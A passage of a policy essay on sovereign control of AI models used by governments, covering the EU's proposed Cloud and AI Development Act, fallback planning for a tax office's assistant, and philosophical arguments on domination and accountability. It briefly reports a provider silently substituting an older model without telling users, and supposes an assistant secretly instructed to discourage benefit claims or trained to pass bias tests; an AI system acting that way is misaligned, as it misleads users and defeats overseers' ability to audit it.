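Satellite navigation offers a test of whether governments would believe a guarantee of continued access. When President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, the US government said it had no intention of ever resuming the practice. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to warn that signals from Galileo, Europe's planned navigation system, could interfere with military uses of GPS. European governments approved Galileo's development despite American objections, less than two years after the US statement.

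The United States went further in 2007, when it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal in this way. This was more convincing than a statement of intent because a later president could not reverse it simply by giving an order. Europe still carried on with Galileo, which began its first services in 2016. It did so partly because it wanted the jobs, the technology and a military signal of its own, so the project does not prove that anyone expected Washington to switch GPS off.

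Europeans kept using GPS alongside Galileo, and most modern phones use both. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, many users did not notice because their devices relied on GPS and other systems. European governments trusted the American assurances enough to keep using GPS but still wanted a backup.

Countries outside the EU could lose access to European technology too. Britain helped to build and pay for Galileo, then lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. If Europe one day offers Albania an alternative to American AI, Albania would need to ask the EU for the same guarantees that the EU could not get from the United States.

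The closest AI equivalent of the satellites of 2007 would be a model that the supplier cannot switch off. An American president could promise never to repeat the June order, but the next president could withdraw it. A licence to run a sealed copy of the model in a customer's own data centre would be harder to undo.

### Europe's proposed cloud law

The EU failed to get a guarantee and may now require one from its suppliers. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). For now, public buyers follow the existing procurement rules, and international agreements limit how far they can favour European bidders, with exceptions for public order and safety.

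The proposal would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the conditions for each, and the first three levels differ sharply in how they treat a foreign order.

| Level | Can an American-controlled company qualify? | What it must show about foreign orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Nothing specific about orders to stop service |
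| 2 | Yes | It has prevented foreign disruption, and foreign control does not oblige it to apply foreign sanctions or embargoes unless European law accepts them |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | The same as level 2 |

On a strict reading, no American-controlled company could qualify for Level 2, because a company such as Microsoft cannot prevent the US government from giving it an order. But the annexes call for "legal, technical and organisational measures", and an auditor might accept a European board, a promise to sue and a code repository in Switzerland. The customer government would then be relying on the same promises as before, with an auditor's approval. Providers could also choose which independent auditor to use.

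In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) think the looser reading is possible and that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. The proposal seems inconsistent on this point. According to its preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, the "tailored versions" that cloud companies now sell do not solve the problems of foreign laws or possible disruption.

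American companies object for the opposite reason. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, called the proposal discriminatory on the day it came out. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out its position. The complaint is stronger against the proposal's industrial policy than against its rules on continuity. Members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control and help its technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A buyer could award up to 15 points out of 120 for a bid's contribution to European technology, even if that contribution did not make the service harder to cut off.

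Those points would apply to purchases of both innovative cloud services and AI systems, but the assurance levels apply only to cloud services. A model that a ministry reaches through an API looks like a cloud service, but the proposal treats AI systems as a separate category in places, so a supplier might argue that the levels do not cover its model. The levels also include no hardware requirements, so a service could qualify even if it ran entirely on American chips.

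The larger gap is that governments would have to use level 2 or higher only for work that helps preserve "public order" in certain sectors, such as defence, justice and other critical services. Warso and Irion report that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1. If a member state put its tax ministry's assistant at level 1, the supplier could meet every requirement and still withdraw the model within 90 minutes of an American order.

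Even for critical services, governments would have a year after the law entered into force to assess their risks, and up to another year to move a service that needed a higher level. They could also buy a service that met none of the levels if there was no reasonable alternative or the cost was disproportionate. Both exceptions could easily apply to the best AI models, because no European company makes an equivalent.

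One of level 2's more modest conditions might help sooner. It would require suppliers that rely on security-relevant software from outside the EU to have a written plan for replacing it if another country imposed restrictions. A tax ministry could ask for such a plan in its next contract without waiting for the law, and have the supplier test it once a year by running the assistant on a different model for a day.

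## Which remedy works in which case, and who answers to users

A plan for replacing a supplier is useful only if the replacement would survive whatever removed the original. The table compares how well four remedies would work after the changes in the earlier cases. It assumes a strong version of each. The closed model is a sealed copy on disconnected machines in the customer's country, the customer has negotiated its contract, and the agreement is a binding promise of access, which no government is publicly known to have obtained from the US government.

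| Change | Stored open weights | Closed model hosted at home | Contract | Agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | Works: nobody abroad can stop the copy | Works for a time: the model runs until its licence ends or its parts fail | Fails: the supplier has to obey the order | Works if the US government keeps its promise |
| Sanctions on the customer | Works on the customer's own machines, but a hired host may drop out | Works for a time, without repairs or updates | Partly works: a local court may enforce it if the sanctions come from a third country | Weak: governments sanction those they have fallen out with |
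| Region closed by the company | Works if the model's licence covers the country | Works until the licence ends | Works: the company chose to leave and can owe damages | Weak: the company makes the decision |
| Model retired | Works: the customer keeps the version | Works until the licence ends | Works: it can fix a version and a long notice period | Not needed |
| Silent change of values | Works against later changes, but not against bias already in the weights | Works if staff test each update before installing it | Partly works: somebody has to detect the breach | Partly works: public testing institutes could share their findings |
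| Tuning by the customer's own government | Backfires: officials can retrain the model in private | Weak: the supplier can limit changes but may not see how officials use the model | Weak: the supplier can forbid it, but citizens cannot enforce the ban | Fails, unless a treaty gives citizens access to a court |

Events have tested only a few of these verdicts. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, while Nayara had grounds to go to court in Delhi under its contract with Microsoft. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from how each remedy works.

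Contracts are especially hard to enforce against silent changes. A contract could forbid a provider from substituting an older model, but a tax office would have to notice the substitution before it could complain. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, users normally saw a notice if an older model answered in its place. But they saw none if their request looked like an attempt at distillation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

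Stored open weights protect a country well against foreign companies and governments, but they don't protect its citizens from their own government. An official can fine-tune a private copy without anyone's permission, and no supplier has a record of the change. For people in Albania and Turkey, the most useful agreement between governments in this situation is the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets them take their own state to a court in Strasbourg once they have tried the courts at home. The process usually takes years.

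### A tax office that loses its model overnight

Suppose a tax office's assistant runs on an American model that stops answering at midnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly testing the switch for critical work. This office has done all of that. Its position the next morning depends on a few assumptions:

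- The assistant gets 10,000 questions a day, spread evenly from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m.
- Staff notice the failure at 8 a.m. and take an hour to switch, because they have practised.
- On the office's own test questions, the main model is right 92% of the time, the second supplier's model 90% and the local open-weight model 86%.
- The local server can answer 600 questions an hour. At 2,000 tokens an answer, that is about 330 tokens a second.
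- Twenty officials can each answer five questions an hour by phone, or 1,000 a day in total, as accurately as the main model.

| What still works | Unanswered on the first day | Unanswered on each later day | Extra wrong answers on each later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier and officials | 900 | 0 | 180 |
| Local model and officials | 3,600 | 3,000 | 360 |
| Officials only | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

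If the second supplier is unavailable too, the local server has nine hours left on the first day and answers 5,400 questions. The officials answer 1,000, which leaves 3,600 people without an answer. Over 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, the number without an answer would reach 54,600, compared with 900 if the second supplier were available and 162,000 with the officials alone. A second local server would raise capacity to 1,200 questions an hour and cut the number from 54,600 to 900, so an office that worries about losing both suppliers should probably buy one.

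The extra wrong answers could do more harm than the missing ones, because people who get no answer know they still have to ask. The office could limit the local model to subjects it did well on in tests and send all other questions to the officials. More people would have to wait for an answer, but fewer would claim a deduction they were not entitled to.

These results depend heavily on the one-hour switch. If nobody had practised it and the office took ten days to connect the new model, rewrite the system prompt and check the answers, 90,000 questions would go unanswered even though the office had paid for a fallback.

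The second supplier also has to be independent of the first. Suppose each has a 5% chance of cutting the office off in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

or once in 400 years. But if half of the first supplier's cutoffs come from American orders that also cover the second, the chance is at least

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

or once in 40 years. The probabilities are invented, but they show why Woodward and Rogoyski prefer suppliers from different producer states.

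In practice, that means one American supplier and one Chinese supplier. Many tax offices could not send taxpayers' questions to a company in Beijing. Using a European company that hosts a Chinese open-weight model would avoid this problem, but if the office also kept that model on its own server, both fallbacks would have the same faults. The office could store a different open-weight model instead, but it would then have to test one more model.

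Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights on local machines because a government or company can close a hosted service. They cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. They also point out that the US government has given its own national security agencies similar advice. In a June memorandum, the president told those agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

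A silent change would not trigger any of these fallbacks, because the main model would still be answering. The office should therefore decide in advance which results in its regular tests would make it switch to a fallback.

### The argument for local control

A fallback can keep the assistant running, but it does not settle who ought to control it. The usual argument for giving control to the country's own government is:

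1. People who are subject to a system have a right to somebody who must answer to them for it.
2. Foreign providers and their governments do not have to answer to them.
3. Control should therefore pass to the state that deploys the system.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the deploying state does answer to its people.

#### Why somebody must answer

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that people need this kind of accountability. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without the other's control, even if it never does. On this definition, people under a benevolent despot may live well, but they are not free, because nothing forces the despot to keep treating them well.

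*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It quotes Pettit's earlier definition, in which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices. Hamilton's examples are advertising and social media algorithms, but the definition also fits a rented assistant. Pettit counts deliberately misrepresenting someone's options as interference. If a provider or a ministry secretly told the assistant to discourage claims for childcare costs, it would be interfering with parents' choices even though the claim form was still available. An accidental fault would not count, because Pettit requires intent, but the parents would still need somebody to correct it.

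One objection is that if the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, domination is too common to be worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a professor whose students could drive the professor out of the classroom if they all joined in. By that standard, every professor would be dominated. Defenders of Pettit's approach reply that a group dominates only if it is organised to act together or ready to do so. AI companies and governments clearly meet that condition. In June 2026, a single letter was enough to take two models offline worldwide.

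A more serious limit is that Pettit demands protection only for a set of basic liberties, such as speech, religion and ownership, that everyone can enjoy at the same time. Losing a tax office's chatbot is an inconvenience if people can still phone the office. The case for accountability is much stronger when software helps decide who gets a benefit, or when people have no other way to reach the office.

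#### Whether foreign providers answer to anybody abroad

Foreign providers answer to people abroad more than the argument suggests, at least in large markets. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines got promises of safeguards from xAI by blocking Grok. Hamilton is more pessimistic, because technology companies operate across borders and change their products faster than national regulators can respond. His view is probably closer to the truth for a small country acting alone, such as Albania, with fewer than three million people, than for the EU, which has about 450 million and can fine companies.

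Providers sometimes also protect users from the users' own government. OpenAI's red-line principles, for example, rule out mass surveillance in every deployment, which should include any national version of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote these principles and can change them, so in Pettit's terms the protection resembles the despot's goodwill. That is a sound objection, but a journalist in a country without independent courts is still better off with a protection that a company might withdraw than with none.

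Relying on such protections has a drawback. The Stimson Center warns that limits on access to advanced models leave a few companies and US agencies to decide who may use AI and how it answers. Local users did not choose these companies or agencies and generally cannot remove the people who run them.

#### Whether the deploying state answers to its citizens

Pettit argues that a people is free only if citizens control their state and no outside power dominates it. He counts multinational corporations among the outside powers, which supports the case for local control in a democracy. If the US government can shut down the AI assistant in another country's tax office at its discretion, that country's voters have lost some of their say over their public services.

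A state that its citizens do not control fails the first condition, even if it hosts the model itself. Control of the model would pass from a foreign company to a government that can also fine or imprison its residents.

Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, disagrees with Pettit about how outsiders may treat such states. Pettit holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, but that only states fit to represent their people can make this claim for themselves. Gädeke wants to extend the claim to every state. She argues that dominating an oppressive state also dominates its people, because it limits their basic power to shape their own institutions, and that benefits to individuals do not easily justify such domination.

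Gädeke's argument is a useful warning against treating a foreign company as the people's representative. If OpenAI could veto an autocrat's changes to a chatbot, the country's residents would still have no control over OpenAI. But this does not mean the autocrat should be able to change the chatbot without limits, and Gädeke does not want other countries to ignore domination inside a state.

Governments' ideas of digital sovereignty differ in a similar way. Tanner and colleagues describe China's version as concerned with the power of the state, and Europe's as broader, including choice and agency for society as a whole. A server in the capital could satisfy China's version without giving society any more choice or agency.

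Elections do not guarantee accountability either. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which ruined some families. The Dutch tax authority controlled the software that helped it choose which claims to check, and that software treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Harsh rules and officials' own decisions also contributed to the harm, and for years the courts largely upheld the repayments. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The parents were able to hold their own government to account, but many had already lost their savings by then.

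Supporters of automation hope that software will reduce officials' power to treat people unfairly, and Albania's Diella reflects the same hope. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are free of moods and pride. But Sparks and Jayaram say that citizens must have equal influence over the people who control the algorithm. Otherwise it may just carry out its creators' wishes.

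The argument for local control therefore supports only part of its conclusion. A state has good reason to control whatever it needs to keep a service running, including a stored model, the timing of updates and the ability to change suppliers. It has a much weaker claim to be the only party that can examine how the system behaved. A court, auditor or ombudsman outside the ministry should also be able to see the logs, the system prompt and the exact model version.

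Pettit suggests a test of whether a state dominates its citizens. People who lose out from a public decision should be able to see it as bad luck under rules they share, with no reason to blame officials' hostility or favouritism. A woman who cannot deduct her childcare costs may dislike the law but accept that it applies to everyone. She could not reasonably accept a refusal caused by secret instructions to discourage people like her from claiming.

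### What users need from whoever is in control

Users need to know when they are dealing with AI, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are told. Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A tax office could go further at little cost by showing the supplier, the model version and a reference number under each answer. If somebody later disputed the advice, the office could find the conversation and the instructions in force that day.

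People also need an explanation when AI contributes to a decision about them. The EU's AI Act includes a right to one (European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation that uses the system must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This suits countries that rent their models, because citizens can go to a local organisation instead of a company abroad. But that organisation may not know why the model gave a particular answer.

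The right is also limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The rules for these systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. The right would probably not cover an assistant that only gives tax advice, because the assistant makes no decision.

An explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot appeal. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the information people receive must enable them to challenge AI decisions effectively. Article 86 does not itself create a right to appeal, so people have to rely on other laws for that.

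Ordinary law can sometimes be enough. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal disagreed. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and did not need to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. Tax offices could adopt a similar rule and cancel any fine that resulted from their own assistant's advice, even if the person still had to pay the correct tax.

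Individual appeals may miss a fault that affects thousands of people slightly, so someone outside the ministry should test the system as a whole. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as issued in 2019, required federal departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary software they used for automated decisions, and required suppliers to deliver every released version to the department. A company that rents out a closed model over the internet could agree to testing, but it could not deliver each version without giving up sole possession of the weights.

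Tests for political bias need to be especially independent of the government. An ombudsman could collect questions from opposition parties, religious groups and trade unions, put them to the assistant every month and publish the results. Some questions should stay secret so that nobody can train the model to pass the tests. The tests would help detect changes made by a foreign supplier or by the ministry itself, though people would still disagree about which answers were fair.

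Finally, people need a way to reach a human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers managed by software that can cut their hours or dismiss them, typically with no way to contest the decision. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets that person contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

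The tax office's twenty officials could provide this help every day as well as answer the phones during an outage. They would need the authority to overrule the assistant and enough knowledge of tax law to recognise its mistakes. If they typed each caller's question into the same assistant and read out the reply, callers would be no better off, and the office would have no one able to answer questions when the model stopped.
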